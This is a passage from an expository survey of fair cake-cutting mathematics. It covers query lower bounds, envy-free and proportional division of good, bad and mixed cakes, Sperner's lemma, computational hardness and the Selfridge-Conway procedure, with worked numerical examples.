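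Their proof starts from the fact that shares don't overlap. Fewer than half of the people can have a share longer than 2/n, so most people need one that is thin, meaning at most 2/n long, and still worth 1/n to them. To show that such a share is hard to find, they divide the cake into thirds, each third into thirds again, and so on. At each division, one third holds half the value of its block, and the other two hold a quarter each. A thin piece is valuable enough only if the rich third was chosen in at least about four in ten of the divisions that lead down to it. An opponent who decides which thirds are rich only as the queries come in can ensure that each query reveals at most two rich thirds on the way to any one piece. The number of divisions grows like log n, so the number of queries needed for one person must grow at least that fast, and most of the n people need such a search.

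Woeginger and Sgall had already proved the bound for connected pieces. In their examples, only one left-to-right order of the people gives everyone a fair share, so a procedure has to discover that order. Arndt, Pruhs and Tran (2026) use the same examples in *An Ω(n log n) Randomized Lower Bound for Cutting a Cake* to show that randomness doesn't help. There are n! possible orders, and each answer reveals only whether a person's place in the order is before, at or after a certain position. Finding the order therefore takes about log₃(n!) answers on average, which also grows like n log n. If shares may consist of several intervals, nobody knows whether randomness helps. The argument about thin pieces then fails, because a short interval chosen at random has a good chance of being valuable enough.

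For a bad cake, Farhadi and Hajiaghayi prove the same bound in *On the Complexity of Chore Division* (2017) by turning costs into values. They plot the cost of everything to the left of x against x, then swap the axes. The new curve describes a measure in which the old lengths are values and the old costs are lengths. If everyone's cost density is at least 1/2 everywhere, any fair division of a bad cake gives at least a third of the people a piece that is at least 1/(2n) long and costs them at most 1/n. Under the new measure, each of these pieces is at most 1/n long and worth at least 1/(2n), and finding such a piece can take about log n queries. The halving method takes about n log n queries, so it is close to the best possible for a bad cake too.

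These bounds count cut queries and evaluations equally. Earlier researchers mostly counted cuts, and Even and Paz conjectured that no procedure could work with a number of cuts proportional to n unless it used randomness. Arndt, Im and colleagues (2026), in *No, Cake Cutting Really is a Piece of Cake*, refute the conjecture with a procedure that uses a number of cuts proportional to n and up to about n² evaluations.

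The older procedures question everyone about one place in the cake before moving on, while this one questions one or two people about many places. In the simplest case, each person divides the cake into n strips that they value at 1/n each. Suppose one of Ann's strips has j of her other strips to its left. If its left end is to the right of everyone else's j-th mark, the other people all value the part to its left at j/n or more. If its right end is to the left of everyone else's (j + 1)-th mark, they all value the part to its right at (n − j − 1)/n or more. When both conditions hold, Ann can take the strip, any j of the others can share the left part, and the remaining people can share the right part. Such a strip does not always exist, and most of the proof concerns a weaker condition that some strip always meets.

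The result matters if cutting takes a lot of effort and evaluating takes little. Edmonds and Pruhs see no reason to think this is true when heirs share an estate, and halving remains the better choice for those heirs.

### A fair share can leave envy

Suppose three people share a good cake. Ann values all parts equally, so her density is 1 everywhere. Bob and Cal value only the stretch from 1/3 to 1/2, with a uniform density of 6. Ann marks a third of the value at 1/3, and Bob and Cal mark it at 7/18, so Ann takes the piece from 0 to 1/3. Bob and Cal then divide the rest by cut and choose, with the cut at 5/12. One gets the piece from 1/3 to 5/12 and the other gets the piece from 5/12 to 1, so each has half the cake by his own measure. But Ann values the piece from 5/12 to 1 at 7/12 and her own at only 1/3.

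Ann had already left, so she had no say in how Bob and Cal divided the rest. The right half of the cake is worth nothing to either of them, but if they gave it to her, she would have 5/6.

Under the last diminisher and the moving knife, nobody envies a person who left before her, because she valued that person's piece at 1/n or less and values her own at 1/n or more. So only people who leave early can be envious. On a bad cake, too, the envy comes from people who left early. If the three measures are costs, Bob may take the piece from 0 to 7/18, at a cost of 1/3. If Ann and Cal then cut the rest at Ann's midpoint, Cal's share costs nothing by his own measure or by Bob's, so Bob envies him.

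Removing all envy takes many more queries. *A Deterministic Polynomial-Query Protocol for Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (Aziz, 2026) proves bounds that grow like n⁶ log n for a good cake and n⁷ log n for a bad one.

### Unequal shares

People don't always have equal claims. A will may leave 2/5 of a piece of land to Ann and 3/5 to Bob, and each then wants at least that fraction by their own measure. For a bad cake, *Strategyproof and Proportional Chore Division for Piecewise Uniform Preferences* (Francis, 2022) gives each person a workload, the largest fraction of the total burden that she should bear. For example, a nurse on a half-time contract would have half the workload of a full-time colleague.

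If the fractions are ratios of whole numbers, the group can pretend there are more people. In the example of the will, Ann plays two people and Bob plays three, and they run any of the procedures above for five. Each of Ann's two roles gets her at least 1/5 of a good cake, or at most 1/5 of a bad one, by her own valuation. Steinhaus remarked in 1948 that Banach and Knaster's method could handle such shares with slight changes, and Brandl and Mackenzie presume he had this approach in mind.

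This can take more queries than necessary. If Ann's share is 49/100 and Bob's is 51/100, the two of them have to act as a hundred people, and the last diminisher method needs about 5,000 queries. Robertson and Webb's 1998 book gives a better method for two people, which cuts the cake into nearly equal parts. For shares of 2/5 and 3/5, it works as follows.

1. Ann cuts the cake into a piece worth 2/5 to her and a piece worth 3/5 to her.
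2. Bob's values for the two pieces add up to 1, so he values the larger piece at 3/5 or more, or the smaller one at 2/5 or more. If he values the larger piece at 3/5 or more, he takes it, Ann takes the other, and they are done.
3. Otherwise Bob takes the smaller piece. He is still owed one part in three of the larger piece, and Ann is owed two. Bob cuts it into a third and two-thirds by his own measure.
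4. If the two-thirds piece is worth at least two-thirds of the larger piece to Ann, she takes it, and Bob takes the other. If not, she takes the one-third piece, and they share what remains by cut and choose.

For a bad cake, "or more" becomes "or less". The numbers shrink by about half in each round, so the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the common denominator. Brandl and Mackenzie cite a procedure by Ágnes Cseh and Tamás Fleiner that needs 2(n − 1)⌈log₂ c⌉ queries for n people whose shares have the common denominator c, where the brackets mean rounding up. For two people with shares of 49/100 and 51/100, that is 14 queries.

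If even one share is irrational, the shares have no common denominator. Brandl and Mackenzie prove that in this case no procedure is guaranteed to finish within a fixed number of queries, even for two people. In their example, a will divides land between a child and a grandchild, and the child's share x must equal the ratio of the grandchild's share to the child's. So x = (1 − x)/x, which gives x = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. Some procedures always finish, but no fixed number of queries is enough for all possible tastes. With two people, the result also covers a bad cake, because swapping the two shares would turn any bounded procedure for dividing work into one for dividing land.

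The practical difficulty is small. If the child accepts a share of exactly 0.618 (309/500), Cseh and Fleiner's procedure needs 18 queries, and the child loses less than 1/25,000 of the land to rounding.

### When preferences are not linear

All the proofs so far add up values, so they assume additive measures. Without additivity, it may be impossible to give everyone a share worth 1/n of the whole, as with the two heirs to the field and the well. A guarantee then has to be defined by the ways a person could divide the cake herself.

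Two natural guarantees are the Maxmin share and the minMax share. A person's Maxmin share is the most she can be sure of getting if she divides the cake into n shares and picks last. Her minMax share is the least she could get if someone else divides the cake into n shares and she picks first. With an additive measure, both are worth 1/n of the cake. This is because the best share in any division is worth at least 1/n, the worst is worth at most 1/n, and in a division into n equal shares every share is worth exactly 1/n.

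No rule that treats people alike can guarantee everyone more than their Maxmin share, because if everyone had the same tastes, someone would have to take the worst share. Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong (2019), in *Guarantees in Fair Division*, show that a division can always give everyone their minMax share, but not always their Maxmin share. They assume only that a small change to a share causes a small change in how much a person likes it, and the cake may be good, bad or a mixture.

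In one example, Ann and Bob must divide ten hours of some activity. Ann's value for x hours is x(12 − x), so she likes six hours best. Bob's is x(x − 6), so he dislikes a small commitment and likes a large one. Ann's best division is five hours each, which gives her a Maxmin value of 5 × 7 = 35. Bob's best division is all or nothing, which gives him a Maxmin value of 0. To get at least 0, Bob must work no hours or at least six. Ann then works either all ten hours, worth 20 to her, or at most four, worth at most 32, so she cannot get 35. The minMax values are 20 for Ann, from the all-or-nothing division, and −5 for Bob, from five hours each. Ann and Bob can easily both get their minMax values.

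Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong give everyone the minMax share by using Harold Kuhn's 1967 method, which extends Steinhaus's procedure for three people.

1. One person divides the cake into n shares that she likes equally.
2. The others each say which shares they accept, namely those at least as good as their minMax share.
3. The group gives the divider and as many others as possible a share that they accept, in such a way that nobody left over accepts any of the shares handed out.
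4. The people left over repeat these steps with the rest of the cake.

A person left over after a round accepted none of the shares handed out, so each was worse for her than her minMax share. Those shares and the new ones from the next round together divide the whole cake into n shares. By definition, her favorite share in any such division is at least as good as her minMax share, so she will accept at least one of the new ones. The same argument applies if it is her turn to divide. The hard part is proving that a person with arbitrary tastes can always divide the cake into shares she likes equally, which takes advanced topology.

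The minMax share can still be low. Suppose a farmer needs land and water in equal amounts, so that her value for a fraction x of the land and y of the water is the smaller of x and y. If two people share the farm, the worst division for her puts all the land in one share and all the water in the other, which makes both shares worthless to her. Her minMax share is worth 0, while her Maxmin share, half the land and half the water, is worth 1/2.

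A group can guarantee each person more if everyone agrees that the cake is good, or that it is bad. Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2022), in the published version of the paper, describe a bidding procedure that guarantees each person something between her minMax and Maxmin shares. The group first agrees on a neutral measure of size. For a good cake, each person bids the smallest size she would accept, and the lowest bidder chooses any share of that size. The others then repeat the procedure with the rest. For a bad cake, each person bids the largest size she would accept, and the highest bidder chooses a share of at least that size.

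Suppose size is the average of the fractions of land and water, and the farmer bids t. If she wins, she chooses t of the land and t of the water, which is worth t to her. If she loses, the other person may take 2t of the water and no land, which leaves her with a share worth 1 − 2t. The two outcomes are equal when she bids 1/3, so she can secure 1/3.

When workers tire as a shift goes on and each must work a single stretch, a moving knife can guarantee each of them the Maxmin share. Each worker first divides the shift into n consecutive stretches that she finds equally bad. In round k, she calls "stop" at the end of her k-th stretch, and the last worker to call takes the stretch the knife has just covered. If she reaches round k without having taken a stretch, someone else must have called after her in round k − 1, so the knife starts at or beyond the start of her k-th stretch. If she is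 the last to call, she therefore works no more than that stretch, and if she is never last, she works no more than her final one. A worker who prefers less work to more can divide the shift into equally bad stretches in essentially one way, so her minMax and Maxmin shares are the same.

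## Whether an envy-free division exists

Every good cake and every bad cake has an envy-free division if the measures are additive and atomless, although procedures that give everyone a fair share can leave some people envious. If a share may have any number of pieces, one theorem proves this for both kinds of cake. If each share must be a single interval, the proof for a good cake has to be modified to work for a bad one. For a cake with both good and bad parts, whether such a division exists can depend on the number of people.

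### Shares in any number of pieces

If n people have atomless measures v₁, …, vₙ, every piece A of the cake has a list of values (v₁(A), …, vₙ(A)). The Soviet mathematician Aleksei Lyapunov proved in 1940 that the set of all such lists is convex and compact. Convex means that the set contains the line segment between any two of its points, and compact means that it is bounded and contains all its limit points.

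Convexity is easy to see when the densities are constant on thin strips. To get a piece whose value to every person is halfway between the values of A and B, we take every strip that lies in both A and B and half of every strip that lies in only one of them. If the densities vary within the strips, the piece's value is only approximately halfway, and thinner strips reduce the error. The hard part of Lyapunov's theorem is showing that some piece is exactly halfway for everyone.

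Lester Dubins and Edwin Spanier applied the theorem to whole divisions in 1961. The values of a division into shares X₁, …, Xₙ form a table with vᵢ(Xⱼ) in row i and column j. The set of all such tables is also convex and compact. The diagonal of a table is the division's profile, which lists what each person's own share is worth to her. The set of achievable profiles is therefore convex and compact too. Because it is compact, some division maximizes the sum of the values in its profile, and some division maximizes their product.

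On the two-flavoured cake, the profiles that Ann and Bob can achieve fill a parallelogram with corners (0, 1), (3/4, 3/4), (1, 0) and (1/4, 1/4). Dividing a good cake by flavour gives the corner (3/4, 3/4). If the cake is bad, the same points are costs, and the corner with the lowest total cost is (1/4, 1/4).

For each j from 1 to n, the division that puts the whole cake in share j has a table with ones in column j and zeros elsewhere. The average of these n tables has 1/n in every place. By convexity, some division has this average as its table. Everyone values each of its shares at exactly 1/n, so it is an exact division. It is envy-free however the shares are assigned, whether the cake is good or bad.

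The argument also covers a mixed cake, where a person likes some parts and dislikes others. Her measure is then signed, and the value of a piece is the value of its good parts minus the disutility of its bad parts. Applying the theorem to all 2n measures, one of value and one of disutility for each person, gives n shares that everyone considers equal in both value and disutility.

An exact division ignores all differences in taste. If Ann, Bob and Carol each take a third of the chocolate and a third of the vanilla, each has exactly 1/3 of a good cake, although Ann would gladly trade her vanilla for Bob's chocolate. Gale (1993), in a column for *The Mathematical Intelligencer*, makes the same point with two people who halve a loaf at its midpoint, although one likes the crust at both ends and the other prefers the middle. Gale also objects that a share in Lyapunov's theorem can be any measurable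 set, which may be hard to cut in practice. Some divisions are both envy-free and efficient, and the competitive rule finds them.

### Connected pieces of a good cake

In 1980, Walter Stromquist and Douglas Woodall independently proved that a good cake always has an envy-free division into n intervals, one per person (Meunier and Zerbib, 2018, *Envy-free cake division without assuming the players prefer nonempty pieces*). Su presents a proof, following Forest Simmons, that is easier to understand. For three people, it goes as follows.

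1. Two cuts divide the cake into a left piece of length x₁, a middle piece of length x₂ and a right piece of length x₃. The lengths add up to 1, so the possible divisions are the points of a triangle. At each corner, one piece is the whole cake. On each side, one piece is empty.
2. Divide the triangle into many small triangles, and give each of their corners an owner, so that every small triangle has one corner owned by Ann, one by Bob and one by Carol.
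3. At each of these points, ask the owner which piece she would choose if the cake were cut that way, and write down the number of the piece as a label.
4. Find a small triangle with the labels 1, 2 and 3. Its corners are three nearly identical divisions at which Ann, Bob and Carol choose different pieces.
5. Repeat with smaller and smaller triangles.

Step 4 relies on a lemma that Emanuel Sperner published in 1928. The lemma requires the three corners of the large triangle to have different labels, and each point on a side to have the label of one of that side's two corners. A good cake meets both conditions because nobody chooses an empty piece. At the corner where piece 1 is the whole cake, every owner answers 1, and on the side where piece 3 is empty, every owner answers 1 or 2.

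Sperner's lemma has a short proof by counting. We call each small triangle a room and each edge with the labels 1 and 2 a door. A room with the labels 1, 2 and 3 has exactly one door, and every other room has none or two. Adding up the doors room by room counts each interior door twice and each boundary door once. The boundary has doors only on the side between corners 1 and 2, where the labels start at 1 and end at 2, so they switch an odd number of times. The sum is therefore odd, so an odd number of rooms have exactly one door, and at least one room has all three labels.

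Step 5 produces an endless sequence of ever smaller triangles. Infinitely many of them close in on some point, and at least one assignment of pieces to people occurs infinitely often among those. Su assumes that a piece someone prefers at every division in a sequence is still among their favourites at the limit. Under that assignment, Ann, Bob and Carol therefore each get a different favourite piece at the limit point.

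On the good two-flavoured cake, cuts at 0.3 and 0.7 give such a point. Ann values the left piece at 0.45 and the middle at 0.4, so she takes the left piece. Bob takes the right piece for the same reason, and Carol, who cares only about length, takes the middle. The division is still envy-free if both end pieces have length a, for any a from 2/7 to 1/3.

For n people, the triangle becomes a simplex, its counterpart in n − 1 dimensions (a tetrahedron for four people). Su proves Sperner's lemma for the simplex by induction. The doors on the boundary all lie on one face, and their number is odd by the lemma in one dimension lower. He assigns the owners using barycentric subdivision, which repeatedly splits each simplex at the centres of its faces. After the last split, one person owns all the corners that existed before it, and each of the others owns the centres of the faces of a different dimension.

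The proof never adds up values, so it doesn't need additive measures. For example, it covers the builder who has no use for a plot narrower than ten metres, provided that a plot's value rises steadily from zero beyond that width. If no plot is wide enough for her, she is indifferent between them and can name one that isn't empty. A person's choice may even depend on how the rest of the cake is cut.

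If an envy-free division gives each person a single interval, no other division with the same number of cuts makes everyone better off. Gale proved this by comparing an envy-free division P with any other division Q into n intervals. Some interval J of Q lies inside an interval I of P. Whoever gets J in Q likes I at least as much as J, and she likes her own share in P at least as much as I, so she is no better off in Q. The argument for a bad cake is similar. Some interval of Q contains an interval of P, and whoever gets the larger interval has at least as much work as she had in P. Everyone might still gain from a division with more cuts, as with the loaf.

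### Connected pieces of a bad cake

On a bad cake, everyone prefers an empty piece. On the side of the triangle where piece 3 is empty, Sperner's lemma does not allow the label 3, yet every owner chooses piece 3. But at each corner two pieces are empty and the owner likes them equally, so we can choose between them for her. Segal-Halevi (2018), in *Fairly Dividing a Cake after Some Parts Were Burnt in the Oven*, uses this freedom to restore Sperner's conditions. When piece j is the whole cake, the label is j + 1, or 1 if j is the last piece.

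| Place on the triangle | Empty pieces | Label, good cake | Label, bad cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner 1 | 2 and 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Corner 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Corner 3 | 1 and 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Side between corners 1 and 2 | 3 | 1 or 2 | 3 |
| Side between corners 2 and 3 | 1 | 2 or 3 | 1 |
| Side between corners 1 and 3 | 2 | 1 or 3 | 2 |

The corners in the last column have different labels, and each side has the same label as one of its ends. For instance, the side between corners 1 and 2 has the label 3, as does corner 2. Sperner's lemma therefore gives a small triangle with all three labels, and the limit argument works as before.

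The same rule works for n people. If a division has both empty and non-empty pieces, some non-empty piece j comes just before an empty one, counting piece 1 as the piece after piece n. The owner can name that empty piece. Its number, j + 1, is also the label of the corner where piece j holds all the work, and that corner belongs to the face on which the division lies.

On the two-flavoured floor, Bob can scrub the left end, Ann the right end and Carol the middle. If both ends have length a, this division is envy-free for every a from 1/3 to 2/5. Carol must scrub no more floor than either of the others, whereas she had to get at least as much of the good cake as they did, so a = 1/3 is the only value in both ranges.

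Su handles the bad cake through a problem about rent, in which n people rent a house with n rooms and must decide who gets which room and at what price. He shows that they can split the rent so that each prefers a different room, provided that everyone finds some room acceptable at any prices and always prefers a free room to one that costs money. This becomes a division of chores if room i is replaced by the i-th stretch of work and its price by the length of that stretch, so that a free room becomes an empty stretch.

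Azrieli and Shmaya (2014), in *Rental Harmony with Roommates*, prove a more general result by a different method. By a theorem of the economist Lloyd Shapley, there is a division at which, for every group of non-empty pieces, at least as many people have a favourite in the group as there are pieces in it. Any group that includes an empty piece also has this property, because an empty piece is among everyone's favourites. By Hall's marriage theorem, each person can get a different favourite exactly when every group has this property.

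Their theorem also applies when several people share a room. Suppose six nurses have to cover a night in three stretches, with two nurses on each. If every nurse prefers a stretch of zero length to any longer one, and her preferences have no jumps, the night can be divided so that no nurse would rather work a different stretch.

Azrieli and Shmaya then derive the theorem for a good cake from the one for a bad cake. They place a smaller copy of the simplex inside the original and transfer the good-cake preferences to it. Outside the copy, they let everyone like exactly the pieces of length 1/n or less, which include all empty pieces. The new preferences meet the condition for a bad cake, so some division gives everyone a favourite piece. That division can't lie outside the copy, because every division there has a piece longer than 1/n, which nobody wants. A similar argument rules out the copy's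 boundary, so the division lies in the copy's interior and corresponds to an envy-free division of the good cake.

### Cakes with good and bad parts

Segal-Halevi's examples of mixed cakes include a cake with burnt parts that some children like, land that, because of taxes, is worth owning for some heirs but not for others, and a chore that some members of a family find relaxing at certain times of day. If shares may consist of many pieces, the group can do better than an exact division by dividing each part that somebody likes among the people who like it, and each part that nobody likes among everyone. But this usually gives people scattered shares.

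With connected pieces, Sperner's conditions can fail for a mixed cake. Suppose a person dislikes the cake as a whole but likes some parts of it. When one piece is empty, she may prefer it at some cuts and another piece at others, so all three labels can appear on the same side of the triangle.

Segal-Halevi uses the fact that the three sides of the triangle represent the same divisions. The points (0, 0.2, 0.8), (0.2, 0, 0.8) and (0.2, 0.8, 0) all stand for a cake with one cut at 0.2 and an empty piece. Someone who prefers the long piece at one of these points prefers it at the others too, although its number may change. If every such set of three points has the same owner, the answers along one side determine the answers along the other two.

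Each small triangle with all three labels counts as +1 if the labels 1, 2, 3 run anticlockwise and as −1 if they run clockwise. The total equals the net number of times the labels run through the cycle 1, 2, 3 during one anticlockwise trip around the boundary. If the owner of the corners likes the whole cake, each side contributes k + 1/3 for the same whole number k, so the total is 3k + 1, which can't be zero. If she dislikes it, the three corners can be labelled in eight ways. The eight totals add up to two more than a multiple of three, so at least one of them isn't zero. In either case some small triangle has all three labels, so three people always have an envy-free division.

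Segal-Halevi conjectured that the same was true for any number of people, and Meunier and Zerbib proved it for four people and for any prime number. The conjecture is false in general. In *Envy-free division using mapping degree* (2019), Avvakumov and Karasev prove that a connected envy-free division always exists if the number of people is a power of a prime, such as 4, 5, 7, 8 or 9. For every other number, some preferences allow none, and six is the smallest such number. *Envy-free division via configuration spaces* (2021) contains another proof that a division always exists for prime powers.

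The reason lies in the binomial coefficients. If everyone always prefers the longest piece, the count of fully labelled simplices is 1. Avvakumov and Karasev study how this count can change as the preferences gradually change. A division with k non-empty pieces appears at C(n, k) points of the boundary, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of n places, and the preferences have to agree at all of these points. If n is a power of a prime p, every C(n, k) with k between 1 and n − 1 is a multiple of p, so the count can change only by multiples of p. For n = 4, the coefficients are 4, 6 and 4, so the count is always odd and never zero. For n = 6, they are 6, 15, 20, 15 and 6, and the count can reach zero because 1 + 20 − 15 − 6 = 0. This lets Avvakumov and Karasev construct preferences with no envy-free division.

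In these counterexamples everyone has the same preferences, which need not come from any measure, and the group must hand out the whole cake. Avvakumov and Karasev show that an envy-free division exists for every n if the group may discard unwanted parts and leave some people with nothing.

A signed measure restricts a person's preferences much more. Barman and Verma (2025), in *Fair Division Beyond Monotone Valuations with Applications to Equitable Graph Partitioning*, prove that a connected envy-free division exists for every n if each person's valuation is continuous, values the whole cake at zero or more, and never values two separate pieces together at more than the sum of their values. Signed measures with non-negative totals meet these conditions. If a person's valuation meets them, the values of the pieces add up to at least zero, so at least one non-empty piece is worth zero or more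 to her. She can therefore always name a non-empty piece as her favourite, so Sperner's argument for a good cake applies. None of these results settles the case where six people have signed measures and some value the whole cake at less than zero.

### No finite procedure finds connected shares

The proofs that use Sperner's lemma obtain the division only as a limit. For two people, cut and choose finds an envy-free division with one cut. *Envy-free cake divisions cannot be found by finite protocols* (Stromquist 2008) shows that for three or more people, no finite procedure can guarantee an envy-free division into connected pieces, even if the number of queries has no limit fixed in advance.

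He uses measures that allow only one pair of cuts. In the following example, each person's density is constant on each third of the cake.

| Piece | Dora | Emil | Fay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

With cuts at 1/3 and 2/3, Dora can take the left piece, Emil the middle and Fay the right, and nobody is envious. Any other cuts fail:

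- If the middle piece extends further on either side and loses nothing on the other, Dora and Emil both insist on it.
- If it shrinks on either side and gains nothing on the other, nobody accepts it.
- If both cuts move to the right, Dora and Fay prefer the left piece to the right one, so Emil has to take the right piece. He accepts it only if the strip that the left piece gained is worth at least twice as much to him as the strip that the right piece lost. The densities are so similar that Dora and Fay can't see the strips in the opposite way, with the second worth at least twice the first. Both of them therefore insist on the left piece.
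- If both cuts move to the left, the same argument applies in mirror image.

A procedure must therefore find both cuts exactly. In Stromquist's proof, an opponent chooses the measures while the procedure runs. Whenever somebody's answer would place a mark on one of the two cuts, the opponent slightly changes the other two people's measures near the cuts. This moves the cuts without changing any earlier answer. The changes shrink so that the measures converge to a limit, for which the procedure has never marked the right places. Stromquist compares the task to guessing an arbitrary real number when the only replies are "too high" and "too low".

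The construction also works for a bad cake if each person dislikes two pieces equally and the third more. In the table, 0.32 then replaces 0.36, 0.36 replaces 0.28, and the numbers measure how much each person dislikes a piece. If the middle piece grows, nobody accepts it, and if it shrinks, Dora and Emil both insist on it. If both cuts move to the right, only Dora could accept the left piece, and whenever she does, Emil and Fay both insist on the right one. The opponent can then use the same strategy.

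These impossibility results concern exact envy-freeness with connected pieces. If people accept shares in several pieces, finite procedures exist.

### How hard it is to come close

The proof of Sperner's lemma also gives a way to find an approximate division. The search starts at a door on the boundary, enters the room behind it and leaves through the room's other door if it has one. No room has more than two doors, so the path never returns to a room it has left. It ends either in a room with all three labels or back at the boundary. Since the number of boundary doors is odd, at least one of them leads to a room with all three labels. Any corner of that room is a division at which each person would get a favourite piece if the cuts moved very slightly. The search requires answers only from the owners of corners near the path.

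The number of questions still grows quickly with the number of people. Segal-Halevi reports a method by Xiaotie Deng, Qi Qi and Amin Saberi that places the cuts to within a distance δ in on the order of (1/δ)ⁿ⁻² steps for n people. For δ = 1/1,000, this is about a thousand steps for three people, a million for four and a billion for five, up to constant factors. If people's preferences can be arbitrary, no method does fundamentally better.

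Even with additive measures, which are much simpler than arbitrary preferences, there is probably no fast method for finding a contiguous envy-free division for large groups. *PPAD-Completeness of Contiguous Envy-Free Cake Cutting with Additive Valuations* (Kawase, Roy and Sanpui, October 2026) shows that the problem is PPAD-complete. PPAD is the class of search problems that amount to finding another end of a path in a huge network when one end is known, much like walking from door to door in Sperner's proof. A PPAD-complete problem belongs to this class and is as hard as any other problem in it. The best-known example is computing a Nash equilibrium of a game, and nobody knows a fast algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem.

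Kawase and colleagues prove that finding a nearly envy-free division into connected pieces is PPAD-complete, even when the input gives every measure in full and each density takes only two values, one twice the other, and changes at most six times along the cake. Finding an exactly envy-free division is PPAD-complete too.

Their proof turns a certain kind of game into a cake. Each player picks a number from 0 to 1, and wants to pick 1 if the numbers of certain other players add up to less than 1/2, and 0 if they add up to more. Finding even an approximate equilibrium of such games is PPAD-complete. In the cake, everyone values a piece at roughly its length, so all the pieces are nearly equal in length, and the exact positions of some of the cuts represent the players' numbers. Small bonuses at chosen places move these cuts as the game's rules require. In the earlier hardness proof by Deng,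 Qi and Saberi, a person's preference for a piece could depend on how the rest of the cake was cut, which additive measures don't allow.

The difficulty appears as the number of people grows. The proof turns a game with nine players into a cake for 3,200 people, and it allows envy of only about one part in 10¹⁸. Kawase and colleagues note that for any fixed number of people whose densities are constant on finitely many stretches, an algorithm finds an exactly envy-free division in polynomial time. This means that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the input. The result doesn't contradict Stromquist's theorem, because the algorithm is given the complete densities, while his procedures get information about them only through queries. For large groups, Siddharth Barman and Pooja Kulkarni have a polynomial-time method that keeps each person's envy to little more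 than a quarter of the cake's value.

The hardness result also holds for a bad cake. Kawase and colleagues define each person's cost for a piece as three times its length minus her value for it in the good cake, so value densities of 1 and 2 become cost densities of 2 and 1. The bonuses now make pieces longer instead of shorter, and once they are rearranged, the cuts represent the same game.

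## Envy-free procedures for three persons

No finite procedure can give three people connected envy-free shares, but if a share may have several pieces, five cuts are enough for a good cake. George Gamow and Marvin Stern raised the question of envy-free division in 1958, according to *A Deterministic Polynomial-Query Protocol for Envy-Free Cake Cutting*. In the 1960s John Selfridge and John Conway independently found a procedure for three people. Neither published it, and it first appeared in print in a 1980 article by Woodall, as Ianovski (2012) notes in *Cake Cutting Mechanisms*.

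### The Selfridge-Conway procedure

Bob, Carol and Ann share a good cake.

1. Bob cuts it into three pieces that he values equally.
2. If Carol has two equal favourites among them, she passes. Otherwise she trims her favourite until it is worth exactly as much to her as her second favourite, and sets the trimmings aside.
3. Ann takes the piece she likes best.
4. Carol takes a piece. If she trimmed one and Ann left it, Carol must take that one.
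5. Bob takes the last piece. If Carol passed, they are done.
6. Either Ann or Carol now holds the trimmed piece. The other of the two cuts the trimmings into three parts that she values equally.
7. The holder of the trimmed piece chooses a part first, Bob chooses second, and the person who cut the trimmings gets the last part.

After step 5, nobody is envious. Ann chose first. Carol had two equal favourites, and Ann took at most one of them. Bob always gets an untrimmed piece, which is worth 1/3 to him, and he values no other piece more.

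The trimmings can't make Ann or Carol envious either, because one of them chooses first and the other considers the three parts equal. Since values add up, a person who envies no one in either stage envies no one overall. Bob doesn't envy the person who cut the trimmings, because he chose his part before she got hers.

Bob may envy the other person's part of the trimmings, because she chose before him. But her trimmed piece and all the trimmings together make up one of the three pieces he cut at the start. If v is Bob's measure, L the trimmed piece and T the trimmings,

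v(L) + v(T) = 1/3.

Bob already has a piece worth 1/3, so he would not envy her even if she got all of T. No later step can undo this lead, which is called domination. Procedures for more people depend on creating domination between many pairs of people.

### A run with numbers

Suppose the three share the two-flavoured cake with the same densities as before. Bob, who prefers vanilla, cuts at 5/9 and 7/9. Carol, who cares only about length, values the three pieces at 5/9, 2/9 and 2/9, so she trims the first piece to the stretch from 0 to 2/9. Ann values that stretch at 1/3 and the other two pieces at 1/9 each, so she takes it. Carol takes the piece from 5/9 to 7/9, and Bob takes the last piece.

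The trimmings run from 2/9 to 5/9. Ann has the trimmed piece, so Carol cuts the trimmings at 3/9 and 4/9. Ann chooses the first part, which is all chocolate. Bob chooses the last part, which is half vanilla, and Carol gets the middle one.

| Share | Ann's value | Carol's value | Bob's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: 0 to 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Carol: 1/3 to 4/9 and 5/9 to 7/9 | 5/18 | 1/3 | 7/18 |
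| Bob: 4/9 to 5/9 and 7/9 to 1 | 2/9 | 1/3 | 4/9 |

Nobody values another share more than their own, but the division is not efficient. If Bob traded his strip of chocolate of length 1/18 for an equal length of Carol's vanilla, he would gain 1/18 and she would lose nothing.

The procedure makes at most five cuts: two in step 1, one in step 2 and two in step 6. It takes fewer than 15 queries in the query model (Amanatidis, Christodoulou and colleagues, *An Improved Envy-Free Cake Cutting Protocol for Four Agents*, 2018), and people can run it without a referee (*Lecture Notes on Fair Division*, 2018). The number of cuts also matters when people take turns using one object. *Patience ensures fairness* (2023) turns a cake-cutting procedure into a schedule of turns, under a condition on people's preferences that depends on how many cuts the procedure makes.

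When Ann and Bob prefer different pieces, giving them those pieces immediately can save cuts. If Carol had cut the cake into thirds, Ann would have wanted the left piece and Bob the right one, each valuing their piece at 1/2, and Carol would have accepted the middle. Under the rules above, Ann would still have trimmed the left piece and ended with only 7/18.

Participants in the experiment by Kyropoulou and colleagues rated the procedure as significantly fairer than those that guarantee only a fair share, and it produced substantially less envy. However, it protects only people who report their tastes honestly.

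### Why trimming fails on a bad cake

Suppose Gus, Hana and Ivo have to clean a building. Gus divides the work into three pieces that he considers equally bad. The table gives everyone's costs, with the whole job counted as 36 to avoid fractions. Each person's cost is spread evenly within each piece.

| | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gus | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Hana | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Ivo | 8 | 12 | 16 |

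Hana and Ivo both want X₁. If Hana copies Carol, she needs a tie between the two pieces she dislikes least, so she removes half of X₂. Ivo now counts the rest of X₂ as 6 and takes it, and Hana takes X₁. Gus has to take the whole of X₃ and envies Ivo, because he counts X₃ as 12 and Ivo's piece as only 6.

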